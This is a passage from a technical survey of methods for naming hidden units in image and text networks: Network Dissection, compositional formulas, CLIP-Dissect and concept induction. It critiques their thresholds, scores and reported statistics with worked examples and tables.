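The team published its results for each network and layer on a separate page whose title gives the counts, such as MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*. The table collects six of these pages, each for AlexNet (an early deep image network with five convolutional layers) or a close relative.

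| Training task | Layer | Units that passed | Share | Different names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying scenes | 3 | 101/384 | 26% | 38 |
| Classifying scenes | 5 | 99/256 | 39% | 61 |
| Classifying scenes and objects | 3 | 110/384 | 29% | 40 |
| Matching images to sounds | 5 | 48/256 | 19% | 21 |
| Predicting camera motion | 5 | 37/256 | 14% | 13 |
| Classifying scenes, soon after the start of training | 4 | 166/384 | 43% | 20 |

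Most units in every trained network here fail even this lenient test, and many of those that pass share a name with other units. In the fifth layer of the scene network, six units are named "tree" and five are named "grass". In the third layer, nine are named "grass".

The pass rate can be misleading, because the network in the last row had barely begun to learn, yet it has the highest share of passing units in the table. At least 19 of those units are called "grass", some with an IoU of 0.14, far above the cutoff. Grass has a fairly uniform colour and texture, so perhaps many simple filters overlap with it. Bau and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing networks by the number of different names instead, but Zhou and colleagues point out that this may favour large networks.

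By that count, ResNet came first among the networks they compared, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The best units in ResNet and DenseNet reached an IoU above 0.25 for "bus" and "airplane". Colours and textures dominated the lower layers, and objects and parts became more common higher up. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the 2020 study found units for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, or 93 names for 512 units. (It used a cut at 1% and a different vocabulary, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for AlexNet.)

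The training task also mattered. Networks that learned from unlabelled images had many texture units but few object units. One that learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour units, since its inputs contained no colour. This fits Hinton's explanation that his family-tree network did not encode a person's sex because units tend to represent distinctions that help with the task.

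Bau and colleagues asked human raters to judge the automatic names for units in a version of AlexNet trained on scenes. They selected units for which people had already agreed on a description, then showed new raters 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and asked whether a phrase described most of them. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Sometimes the program and a person described the same pattern differently, such as "crosswalk" and "horizontal lines". Like other tests that use only the most active inputs, this one measures only precision.

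### Combining names into formulas

If six units are all called "tree", either they do the same job or the name is too coarse to tell them apart. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended the search to logical formulas, which allow finer distinctions. For example, one unit that responds to water received the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

OR, AND and NOT correspond to the operators ⊔, ⊓ and ¬ of the description logic, so a formula has an extension and an IoU just as a single name does. But the number of candidate formulas is a problem. The 1,105 concepts that Mu and Andreas used yield about 12 billion three-concept formulas, by the count that *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) gives for formulas that add one concept at a time.

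Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, which follows only a few promising candidates:

1. Score every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Combine each of the ten with every concept in the vocabulary, using AND, OR and NOT.
3. Score the new formulas, keep the ten best and repeat until the formulas reach the maximum length.

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" used logical formulas that combine concepts to name the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes. When each unit was named with a single concept, as in Network Dissection, the mean IoU was 0.059. Formulas of up to ten concepts raised it to 0.099, an increase of 68%, and longer formulas added little.

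Using formulas also meant that fewer units shared a name. When each name was a single concept, a name in use covered 2.61 units on average, and only 42% of names belonged to just one unit. Fifteen units were called "pool table" and twelve "house". With formulas of up to three concepts, 97% of names belonged to just one unit. Mu and Andreas take this as evidence that units are more specialised than single-concept names suggest. The evidence is fairly weak, because there are billions of possible formulas and two units that differ only slightly could easily get different ones.

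A formula can correct a name that is too narrow. Network Dissection called unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, enough to count as a detector. A formula with ten concepts, which joined "bullring", "pitch", "volleyball court", "tennis court" and other sports grounds with OR and excluded "football field" and "railing", raised the IoU to 0.17. The unit apparently responds to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the best single concept for it.

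To find out whether the formulas made sense, Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units by hand. They judged that 40 of them, or 31%, were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to at least some unrelated concepts. The other 88 fell into three groups:

- In 50 units, the concepts were related in meaning, as in a formula about towers or bathrooms.
- In 28 units, the words seemed unrelated but the images had something in common. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" turned out to describe vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.
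- Ten units had a formula of the form "X AND NOT Y", a narrower version of an existing concept.

The 31% depends on what the two researchers noticed. If they had missed the rails, they would have counted that unit as polysemantic. The opposite mistake is also possible, since someone looking for a common element in a few images may find one that has nothing to do with the unit.

### Why longer formulas score higher

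Part of the rise in IoU follows from the method. Every formula with up to three concepts is also a formula with up to ten, so the best score cannot fall when the limit goes up. La Rosa and Gilpin note that with no limit on length, the best IoU would approach 1. (Strictly, the labels must also distinguish the active pixels from the rest, because no formula can separate two pixels that have the same labels.)

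The unit from the ten pictures shows how this happens. With a threshold of 0.5 and no "vehicle" in the vocabulary, the best single name for its four pictures was "visible wheel", with an IoU of 0.75. Two formulas do better:

- "Visible wheel OR train" has an IoU of 1.
- "Man-made thing AND NOT table AND NOT clock" also has an IoU of 1.

The second formula just removes the two exceptions by name. The formulas agree on all ten pictures but not on a chair, which only the second one includes. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a formula will fit the next picture. In an extreme case, a unit is active only on the clock and the lake. "Clock OR lake" fits it perfectly, but only lists what activated the unit and doesn't identify what the two have in common.

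A longer formula explains more than a shorter one if it leads to a correct prediction that the shorter one did not. The sports-ground formula may do so, because a person who sees the pattern in its list would expect a sports ground missing from the list, such as a hockey rink, to activate the unit too. The formula itself, taken literally, covers a hockey rink only if the rink also has one of the listed labels.

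Mu and Andreas also tried the method on a language network that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The mean IoU was still rising with formulas of more than 30 concepts, but some short formulas fitted well. For example, one unit was active mainly when the second sentence contained the word "nobody", and a formula built around that word had an IoU of 0.465.

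### Finding the best formula

Beam search can miss the best formula because it discards a concept that scores poorly alone, even if it would fit the unit well when combined with another. For instance, "white" covers far more pixels than a unit for white tables responds to, so its own score is low, but "white AND table" may fit the unit well.

La Rosa and Gilpin, who last revised their paper in May 2026, found a way to guarantee that the search finds the best formula. For each partial formula, their program calculates an upper and a lower bound on the IoU it could reach with more concepts added. If the upper bound for one formula is below the lower bound for another, the program can discard the first and all its extensions. The bounds take little computation because they mostly use pixel counts for each concept: how many of its pixels activate the unit, how many do not, and how many also have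 another label. The upper bound is never too low, so the program cannot discard the best formula by mistake.

"Best" here means best among formulas that combine concepts with only OR, AND and AND NOT, use each concept at most once, and add concepts one at a time up to a fixed length, typically three. The researchers compared the exact search with beam search on Broden under these limits. The IoU figures are averages over the units for which the two methods gave different formulas.

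| Network | Units with a different formula | Mean IoU, beam search | Mean IoU, exact search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The formulas changed more than the scores did. The two formulas contained different concepts in 73% to 93% of cases, depending on the network. Even the best formulas had a mean IoU below 0.08, so poor searching explains very little of the poor fit for these units. The remaining causes are the vocabulary, the short formulas, the coarse maps and the units themselves.

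Some pairs of formulas had the same score but different meanings. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", and the exact search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". They differ only for ball pits in dining rooms, which no Broden image shows. La Rosa and Gilpin call this part of the beam-search formula "unverified", because no image in the dataset could test it. This is Quine's problem of the heart and the kidney again, but a program can detect it by checking which labels never occur together.

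The exact search that provides this guarantee took about 96 minutes per unit on Broden, roughly as long as ordinary beam search. A beam search guided by the new bounds took about two minutes. Trying every formula without the bounds would have taken an estimated 400 million hours. The exact search is slowest for units that no formula fits well, so the researchers suggest using beam search for those units.

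### Replacing the labels with a model

*CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating textual explanations, points out that Network Dissection and compositional explanations need images with labelled regions and apply mainly to convolutional units. Labelling regions by hand is slow, so few such datasets exist, and their labels cover a limited set of concepts.

The 2020 version of Network Dissection labelled images with a segmentation model, a network that marks which pixels belong to which object. This raised the number of concepts to 1,825 and let the researchers use images without hand-made labels. But the segmentation model's mean IoU was only 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts. If it mislabels a region, a unit that responds correctly to that region gets a lower score.

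CLIP-Dissect, by Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng, names units without labelled regions. It uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. CLIP converts an image or a piece of text into a list of numbers, and the lists for an image and a fitting description are similar, so comparing lists gives a match score for any image and any word. CLIP-Dissect records the unit's activation for each image in a stimulus set, uses CLIP to score every image against every word in a vocabulary, and picks the word whose scores across the images most resemble the unit's activations.

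An example with invented match scores shows the idea. It uses four of the ten pictures and two candidate words.

| Picture | Activation | Match with "vehicle" | Match with "wheel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Train (wheels hidden) | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Table | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Lake | 0 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

With correlation as a simple measure of resemblance, "vehicle" scores 0.98 and "wheel" 0.78, so the unit is called "vehicle". Nobody had to decide which pictures show a vehicle, and the comparison needed no membership threshold. (CLIP-Dissect itself offers other measures of resemblance.)

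Anyone can change the word list by supplying a text file with one concept per line, according to the instructions in the code repository *CLIP dissect*. The repository also uses lists of 3,000, 10,000 and 20,000 common English words, and the longest is about 17 times the size of Broden's vocabulary. The images can be changed just as easily, so a hospital could use its own X-rays without outlining anything in them.

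Naming units with CLIP instead of labelled regions loses information about location. If most of the horses in the stimulus set stand in fields, a score for a whole image cannot show whether a unit responds to the horse or to the field behind it. Labelled regions separate the two within a single picture. CLIP's errors also carry over into the names. If CLIP confuses two kinds of lung marking, the names will be wrong too, and a hospital has no labels to check them against. Finally, unlike an IoU, a resemblance score does not show how much of the unit's activity lies outside the concept.

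La Rosa and Gilpin cite several more methods from 2022 to 2024 that use large pretrained models to describe units in words. Their own method, the newest of those discussed here, keeps labelled regions because it aims to describe where in an image a unit is active. An external model can supply the labels instead of people, in which case the method's guarantee applies to that model's labels. The same kind of search also works for things other than single units, and Oikarinen and colleagues include the features of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to break a layer's activations into more interpretable parts.

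### When the right name is missing

A search cannot return a name that is not in its vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this about Broden and give the example of a unit that detects the corner of a room, for which Broden has no label. A unit that detects something narrower than any label, such as the leg of a wooden stool, is also hard to name. Its IoU with "chair" is low because most of a chair is not a leg.

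A unit that overlaps with nothing on the list has an IoU below the cutoff and goes unnamed, which is better than getting a false name. But a cutoff of 0.04 is too low to rule out names that are merely related to the right one, so unit 106 passed as a "bullring" detector. A higher cutoff would reject more of these names, but it would also exclude units like the airplane detector.

Formulas can also help when a concept is missing from the list, because they can build it from concepts that are there. This worked reasonably well for sports grounds. For vertical rails it produced "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", three things that have rails, and a person had to look at the pictures to see the connection. Formulas can only narrow or join regions that people have labelled, so they cannot draw a boundary that no label follows.

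The most direct remedy is a longer word list, which CLIP-Dissect can use with little extra computation. An added word helps only if the image-text model has learned it and the stimulus set contains suitable images. Longer lists also contain more near-synonyms and produce more accidental matches, so the best name may score only slightly higher than the second-best. Arranging the names in a class hierarchy would at least let researchers move from "bullring" to a more general class. Models that write their own descriptions have no explicit list, but they are still limited to what they can recognise and express. Some units may respond to a pattern for which no language has a short name.

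The vocabulary affects what a good score means. Mu and Andreas compared each unit's IoU with the network's accuracy on the inputs that activate the unit. In the scene network the correlation was 0.31, so the network tended to be right more often when units with better-fitting formulas were active. In the language network the correlation was −0.60. The vocabulary there consisted mainly of single words, parts of speech and measures of word overlap, so it best described units that followed crude rules, such as treating "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. With a vocabulary for what sentences mean, other units might have scored best. Mu and Andreas therefore warn that the absence of an explanation does not prove that a network does not encode a concept.

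## Can names be deduced from a large class hierarchy?

A class hierarchy consists of statements such as "every bus is a motor vehicle" and "every motor vehicle is a vehicle". A program can deduce from these statements that a picture tagged "bus" shows a vehicle. Pascal Hitzler, Abhilekha Dalal and their colleagues at Kansas State University use such deductions to name hidden units. They take the names from a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia, compared with 1,197 concepts in Broden. They also want a person to be able to check the steps of the naming procedure, which is hardly possible when a trained network such as CLIP chooses the names.

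### Concept induction

Concept induction comes from research on the Semantic Web, an effort to publish data in a form that programs can reason about. It needs a set P of positive examples, a set N of negative examples, and a knowledge base K with a class hierarchy and facts about the examples. It searches for a class description E that K entails for every positive example and for no negative one. If no description separates the two sets perfectly, it returns the closest it finds.

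Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, apply this to a hidden unit in four steps:

1. Run a stimulus set of images through the network and find the unit's highest activation.
2. Take the images that reach at least 80% of this maximum as positive examples and those at or below 20% as negative examples. Images in between drop out.
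3. Link each image to the hierarchy through its tags, the names of the objects that people have marked in it. A tag matches a class only if the two are spelled the same.
4. Search for descriptions that separate the examples, and take the one with the highest coverage as the unit's label.

The search program, ECII (Efficient Concept Induction from Individuals), uses shortcuts, so it may miss the best description. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* that DL-Learner, a program that supports richer logical statements, cannot handle a hierarchy of this size.

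Coverage is the share of examples that a description puts on the correct side:

coverage(E) = (positive examples that fit E + negative examples that do not) / (all examples)

The ten pictures from the first section can serve as a small test. The unit's highest activation was 0.95, so the cut-offs are 0.76 and 0.19. The bus, the bicycle and the car are positive examples, and the dog, the tree, the lake and the face are negative ones. Suppose each picture has one tag, and in the hierarchy buses and cars are motor vehicles, motor vehicles and bicycles are vehicles, and vehicles are man-made things.

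| Description | Positives that fit | Negatives that do not fit | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 1 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 |
| Motor vehicle | 2 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 6/7 ≈ 0.86 |
| Vehicle | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| Man-made thing | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 1 |

No picture has the tag "vehicle", so the program had to deduce that label. But "man-made thing" scores just as well. The table and the clock would have counted against it, but they were left out because their activations, 0.45 and 0.40, lie between the cut-offs. Leaving out this middle range removes doubtful cases, but it also removes the pictures that best distinguish a good name from one that is too broad.

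Coverage is also misleading when negative examples far outnumber positive ones. With 5 positive and 495 negative examples, a description that fits no image has a coverage of 495/500 = 0.99. This probably explains why coverage was so uninformative in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023). Every label scored above 0.96, so none was rejected for low coverage, though many later failed on new pictures.

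### Testing the labels on web images

The main study used ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs in which people have marked the objects. The researchers trained a ResNet50V2, a deep image network, to distinguish ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms, bedrooms, highways and streets. It classified 86% of the validation images correctly. They then ran 1,370 images through the network and examined a layer of 64 hidden units near the output. Fourteen units were never active, and ECII produced labels for the other 50.

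To test a label, the researchers searched for it on Google Images and downloaded up to 200 pictures. They used 80% of these to decide whether to confirm the label and kept the rest for a statistical test. They confirmed a label if at least 80% of its pictures activated the unit, regardless of how often other pictures did. Twenty units had confirmed labels, 19 of them distinct because two units were both labelled "skyscraper". The table shows some of the results.

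| Unit | Label | Coverage | Active on the label's pictures | Active on other pictures | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | crosswalk | 0.994 | 89% | 29% | yes |
| 41 | open fireplace and coffee table | 0.992 | 89% | 16% | yes |
| 0 | building | 0.997 | 89% | 72% | yes |
| 43 | central reservation | 0.986 | 96% | 85% | yes |
| 26 | skyscraper and river | 0.995 | 78% | 35% | no |
| 20 | fire hydrant | 0.990 | 6% | 13% | no |
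| 60 | paper towels and jar | 0.999 | 0% | 1% | no |

The captions in the papers define "active" as above 80% of the unit's maximum, but the figures fit only if any activation above zero counts. According to the 2023 paper, 91% of the 47 crosswalk pictures kept for the statistical test activated unit 1 at 8.72 or more, which is 80% of its maximum of 10.90. The median activation for those pictures would then have to be at least 8.72, but it was 4.13. The 2026 paper also repeats many of the percentages in another table, in a column for activations above zero.

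A confirmed label therefore means that most of its pictures activated the unit at least slightly. This criterion is lenient for a unit that is active most of the time. Unit 43 responded to 85% of the pictures found with other labels, so an unrelated label could easily have passed.

The statistical test, a Mann–Whitney U test, is a useful addition because it compares the label's pictures with the others. It ranks all the pictures by activation and checks whether the label's pictures rank higher than chance would explain. Nineteen of the 20 units passed at the usual 5% level. For unit 1, the mean activation was 4.17 on crosswalks and 0.67 on other pictures. The one label that failed was "building", with means of 2.08 on buildings and 1.81 on other pictures. The test also supports "central reservation", because unit 43 was about twice as active on those pictures as on the rest.

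### Comparison with CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4

Dalal and colleagues ran two other naming methods on the same 64 units. CLIP-Dissect, which matches activations with CLIP's scores for words, drew its names from 20,000 common English words. For the other method, they gave GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, the tags of the positive and negative examples and asked it to suggest classes of objects or general scenes that distinguished the positive ones. To keep the prompt short, they included only one negative image per scene class.

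| | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units with a confirmed label | 20 | 8 | 27 |
| Different confirmed labels | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Units that also passed the statistical test | 19 | 8 | 25 |

(The last figure may be too low by one. For one of GPT-4's two failures, the paper gives a z-score of −2.4 and a p-value of 0.164, but that z-score corresponds to a p-value of about 0.016.)

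The researchers conclude that concept induction performed best, mainly because it found the largest number of different labels. GPT-4 named the most units, but variety seems the better measure here because many of GPT-4's labels, such as "Bedroom", "Kitchen" and "Street Scene", more or less repeat the classes the network was trained to output. These labels reveal little about how the network recognises a bedroom. Neither count shows which method's labels are more accurate.

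Unit 3 shows why it is difficult to choose between names. ECII's best label for it was "night table" and its second-best was "pillow". CLIP-Dissect's label was "dresser" and GPT-4's was "Bedroom". All four labels were confirmed, with 90% to 98% of their pictures activating the unit, and all four passed the statistical test. Night tables, pillows and dressers usually occur together in bedrooms, so pictures of any of them may activate a unit that responds to just one, or to something else in the room. Choosing between the names would require pictures that show one of these things without the others, such as a pillow on a shop shelf.

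The researchers also tested whether the layer as a whole contains information about each concept. They trained simple classifiers to decide from all 64 activations whether a picture shows the concept. With linear classifiers, the average accuracy was 91.5% for the 69 concepts from concept induction, 91.6% for the 22 from CLIP-Dissect and 87.6% for the 21 from GPT-4. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant.

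Dalal and colleagues point out that the best 22 concepts from concept induction reach 96%, but this unfairly compares the top third of one list with the whole of another. And a classifier that uses 64 units at once can succeed even if the name doesn't fit any single unit.

### Which labels people prefer

Barua, Widmer and Hitzler (2024), in *Concept Induction using LLMs*, asked people to compare descriptions from ECII, GPT-4 and human raters. Each question showed two groups of eight photographs from different scene categories, such as bakeries and apartment buildings, and two lists of seven concepts. Participants chose the list that better described what the first group had and the second did not. The researchers recruited 300 people for 45 such pairs of groups and analysed the answers of 265, after excluding those who repeatedly failed attention checks.

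- Participants preferred the human list to ECII's in 83% of comparisons.
- They preferred the human list to GPT-4's in 69%.
- They preferred GPT-4's list to ECII's in 63%.

The bakery pictures suggest why GPT-4 usually beat ECII. ECII's list was "basket, bread, cake, ceiling, floor, person, wall", while GPT-4's began with "bakery shop" and "pastry display". Participants chose GPT-4's list 72 times and ECII's 12 times. GPT-4 recognised the kind of place from its contents. ECII could use only tagged objects and the classes above them in the hierarchy, so it could not deduce "bakery" from breads and cakes.

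The same freedom led GPT-4 into errors. For a beauty salon, its list included "public transport". The tags included "streetcar" and "tram", perhaps because someone had tagged a salon trolley and the dataset added synonyms for the wrong kind of trolley. Participants preferred ECII's list, which mentioned a hair dryer and a swivel chair, by 66 to 22. Overall, ECII beat GPT-4 on 12 of the 45 pairs and tied on two. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer language models may well make fewer such mistakes.

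The human lists had an advantage because the three people who wrote them saw the photographs, whereas both programs received only tags. More importantly, the photographs were grouped by scene category rather than by a hidden unit's activations, so a list that named the category was bound to look good. The study therefore measures how much people like a description of some pictures, which matters for an explanation, but it provides no evidence about which method names hidden units correctly.

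### A second image dataset

In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025) repeated the procedure with SUN2012, another collection of labelled scenes. They used ten categories, most of them the same as before, and an InceptionV3 network that reached 93% accuracy on validation images. For each label they used up to 100 web pictures, 80 for confirmation and 20 for the Mann–Whitney test. Of the 64 units they examined, 32 had confirmed labels, and 29 of those passed the test.

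The paper compares these 32 units with 19 in the ADE20K study, but 19 was the number of different labels there. The number of confirmed units rose from 20 to 32, and the number of different labels rose from 19 to 24. Six units are labelled "snowy mountain", which is also one of the ten scene categories. Five of the 32 labels fell below the 80% mark on the 20 pictures kept for the test, so some of the confirmations were probably due to chance.

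The method appears to carry over to another network and dataset. "Crosswalk" was again one of the more selective labels, with its unit active on 81% of crosswalk pictures and 23% of others. Some labels are harder to believe. One unit in this scene classifier, labelled "broccoli and cheese", was active on 94% of matching pictures and 39% of the rest. The classifier has no food category, but its kitchens and dining rooms may contain food, so the unit may respond to something those rooms share with food photographs.

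### News articles

In *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025) adapted the procedure to text. They trained an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, to sort news articles into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. It classified about 90% of them correctly. As before, they studied a layer of 64 units and used the 80% and 20% cut-offs to choose examples.

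To name each unit, the researchers looked for words that were characteristic of the positive articles and uncommon in the negative ones. They looked these words up in WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning, and used the most common noun sense. The names did not come from ECII or from any deduction from a hierarchy, so the results are not evidence for or against concept induction itself.

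For each unit, GPT-4 wrote 20 sentences that contained the unit's concepts and 20 that did not. The researchers used half of each set in a first round and half in a second. The first round confirmed 31 of the 53 units with usable labels. In the second round, 25 of these 31 again responded to at least eight of the ten sentences containing their concepts, and 23 of the 25 passed the Mann–Whitney test.

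Few labels go beyond the four news topics. Seven of the 25 units have labels about Iraq, Baghdad and the Gaza Strip, and several others are called "software, code, internet". The three units called "company, institution" did worst. Two failed the statistical test, and the third passed narrowly.

The reported statistics are also inconsistent. For 20 of the 25 units, the paper gives a z-score of −3.78, the most extreme value possible when comparing ten sentences with ten others. This score means that every sentence with the concept activated the unit more than every sentence without it. But for 15 of these units, the paper reports that one or two sentences with the concept fell short of the activation cut-off while at least one sentence without it passed. These results cannot both be true of the same sentences, so the p-values for these 15 units are unreliable.

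### How transparent is the procedure?

Dalal and colleagues present transparency as a main advantage of concept induction. They argue that using a network or a language model to choose a name means explaining one black box with another. With concept induction, each explanation "can be traced back to logical reasoning steps", and they recommend the method where provable correctness matters most.

A person can check the deduction in the small example by following the steps from "bus" to "motor vehicle" to "vehicle", counting the examples that fit, and recalculating the coverage. If a label looks wrong, they can find the tag or the statement in the hierarchy that led to it. CLIP-Dissect also uses a formula for its final comparison, but nobody can explain in the same detail why CLIP gave a picture a particular score.

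What the deduction proves, though, is that certain tagged pictures belong to a class. It does not prove that the hidden unit detects that class, which is why the researchers had to test their labels on new pictures, and why most of the 50 failed. The proof also depends on inputs that people chose or produced:

- **The tags.** A negative example counts as correctly excluded if the knowledge base does not entail the description. An object that nobody tagged is therefore treated as absent. For a later analysis, Dalal and colleagues found ADE20K's tags too incomplete and paid crowdworkers to add missing ones to 1,050 images.
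- **The hierarchy.** Programs built it from Wikipedia's categories, and the 2023 paper acknowledges that it contains imperfections. Its size is also a little misleading, because a class can describe an image only if it matches one of the image's tags or lies above one. Most of the confirmed labels are ordinary object names.
- **The examples.** Dalal and colleagues say that they chose the 80% and 20% cut-offs mostly ad hoc. Other cut-offs made little difference in an early trial, but that trial used a poorly trained network.

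Matching by spelling causes another problem, because a word can have several meanings. ECII's first two suggestions for unit 62 were both "sideboard", but only 21% or 22% of web pictures of sideboards activated the unit. Its third suggestion, "buffet", was confirmed, with 84% of the pictures activating the unit. A buffet can be a piece of furniture much like a sideboard, but a web search for the word may mostly return tables full of food. If so, the test confirmed a different concept from the one ECII deduced.

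The ranking of suggestions is just as delicate. For unit 1, "crosswalk" had a coverage of 0.994 and the third suggestion, a description made up of "bushes" and "bush", had 0.993, so a few changed tags could have reversed their order. For unit 50, the top suggestion, "night table", failed on the web pictures, while the second, "pillow", activated the unit in 99% of cases.

People can at least correct the inputs, because they are explicit. Dalal and colleagues suggest that a medical version could use a specialised hierarchy with terms such as "pleural effusion", which a list of common English words would lack. A hospital would also need tagged images, whereas CLIP-Dissect can work with untagged ones. The tags would have to include whatever the unit responds to. In the X-ray example from the first section, the unit responds to one hospital's markings. If radiologists had tagged only medical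 findings, ECII could not return "hospital marking", and it might return "lung opacity" even though its deductions were valid.

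## How active must a unit be to count?

The cut-offs mentioned so far differ widely. Giordano and Theseider Dupré count every input with an activation above zero, Network Dissection counts the top 0.5% of a unit's activations, and concept induction takes its positive examples from inputs that activate the unit to at least 80% of its maximum. The choice of cut-off can change which name fits a unit best.

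### One unit under several rules

For the ten pictures, the best name was "vehicle" at a threshold of 0.5 and "visible wheel" at 0.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 also includes the pictures of the table and the clock, and the best name becomes "man-made thing". The accompanying table shows the results of applying the common rules to the same activations, with these three names as the vocabulary.

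| Rule | Pictures that count | Best name | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above zero | 8 | man-made thing | 0.75 |
| Above 0.2 | 6 | man-made thing | 1 |
| Above 0.5 | 4 | vehicle | 1 |
| Above 0.8 | 3 | visible wheel | 1 |
| At least 80% of the maximum (0.76) | 3 | visible wheel | 1 |
| Top 10% of pictures | 1 | visible wheel | 0.33 |

Each name fits perfectly at some cut, so a perfect score is no evidence that the cut was right. "Man-made thing" is the best name for every cut below 0.45, and "visible wheel" for every cut from 0.60 up. "Vehicle", which looked like the obvious label in the first section, is the best name only for cuts between those two values.

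The rules also have different weaknesses. Counting everything above zero makes some sense for rectified linear units, which pass nothing on when their activation is zero, but it treats the faintest response like the strongest. A fixed value such as 0.5 is useful only if all units have roughly the same scale. A fraction of the maximum adapts to each unit's scale, but it depends on a single input. Adding an eleventh picture with an activation of 1.9 would raise the 80% cutoff to 1.52, and none of the original ten would count.

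A top-quantile threshold is much less sensitive to one extreme input. But it fixes in advance how many inputs count as activating a unit, so a unit for sky and a unit for pool tables get the same number, no matter how common sky is in the pictures.

Another option is to compare units with each other. *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2025) counts a unit as active on a short frame of speech if its value is in the top λ% of values in that frame, where the researchers choose λ. The same moderate activation can therefore count in one frame but not in another where more units have higher values.

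### Scores without a cut

Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by scoring the activations directly. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) introduced INVERT, a naming method that uses the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen input with the concept activates the unit more than a randomly chosen input without it. As *CoSy* points out, INVERT needs labelled inputs but not labelled regions.

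On the ten pictures, the AUC is 1 for all three names. Every picture with a visible wheel activates the unit more than every picture without one, and the same is true of vehicles and of man-made things. The AUC therefore can't distinguish a name from a broader one if the pictures that fit each name rank above all the others. For one unit in a scene classifier, the INVERT researchers found that names with a high IoU also tended to have a high AUC, but this doesn't resolve such ties.

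Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores for this kind of weakness. They took the labels of a correct concept and either deleted half at random, which made the concept too narrow, or added extra ones, which made it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Thirteen scores failed the test, including the AUC. The five that passed were correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and the area under the precision–recall curve.

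Correlation needs no cut, and on the ten pictures it gives 0.89 for "vehicle", 0.88 for "man-made thing" and 0.85 for "visible wheel". A graded version of IoU, modelled on the fuzzy semantics, adds up the smaller of the two degrees for each picture and divides by the sum of the larger ones. It gives 0.67 for "man-made thing", 0.66 for "vehicle" and 0.59 for "visible wheel". The two scores rank different names first, so anyone who avoids choosing a cut must still choose a score. But the small differences show that the activations fit the names almost equally well, which an IoU of 1 at a convenient cut would hide.

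Perhaps the unit should not have to have one name. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts that predicts its activation. For the ten pictures, one such sum is

0.4 × man-made thing + 0.2 × vehicle + 0.3 × visible wheel,

where each concept counts as 1 if it fits the picture and 0 if it doesn't. The sum gives 0.9 for the bus, 0.6 for the train, 0.4 for the table and 0 for the dog, and it is never off by more than 0.1. It uses all three names and explains why each one won at a different cut.

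Their program finds such sums automatically, with up to ten concepts per unit. One unit in ResNet-50, an image classifier, responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A method that used only the images that activated the unit most would have missed its response to dog-like animals.

### A ceiling on IoU

The activation threshold also limits how high a unit's IoU can be, whatever the unit responds to. Let A be the set of active pixels and C the set of pixels that show the concept.

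1. The overlap of A and C is part of both sets, so it is no larger than the smaller one.
2. The union of A and C contains both sets, so it is no smaller than the larger one.
3. The IoU is therefore at most the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger one.

With a cut at the top 0.5%, a unit's IoU with a concept that covers 5% of the pixels cannot exceed 0.5/5 = 0.1. The unit may be active only on that concept, with a precision of 1, and still get no more than 0.1. La Rosa and Gilpin write the IoU in a form that makes the reason clear:

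IoU = active pixels inside the concept / (all active pixels + inactive pixels inside the concept)

In this example, the inactive pixels inside the concept make up at least 4.5% of the data, so the denominator is at least ten times the share of active pixels.

Network Dissection requires an IoU above 0.04. Because of the ceiling, a unit with a 0.5% cut can't reach this level for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels or less than 0.02%. For example, a unit that is active only on sky could fail to count as a sky detector because sky covers too many pixels. Both limits assume that the unit's active share is also 0.5% in the images that count for the concept.

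Large sets can have a high IoU by chance. If a unit is active on a random half of the pixels and a label covers an independently chosen random half, they share about a quarter of the pixels and together cover about three quarters, so the IoU is about 0.33. This is higher than the IoU of the best object detectors in Network Dissection. IoUs from different cuts are therefore not directly comparable, and each needs to be compared with the highest IoU possible at that cut and the IoU expected by chance.

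### Five ranges per unit

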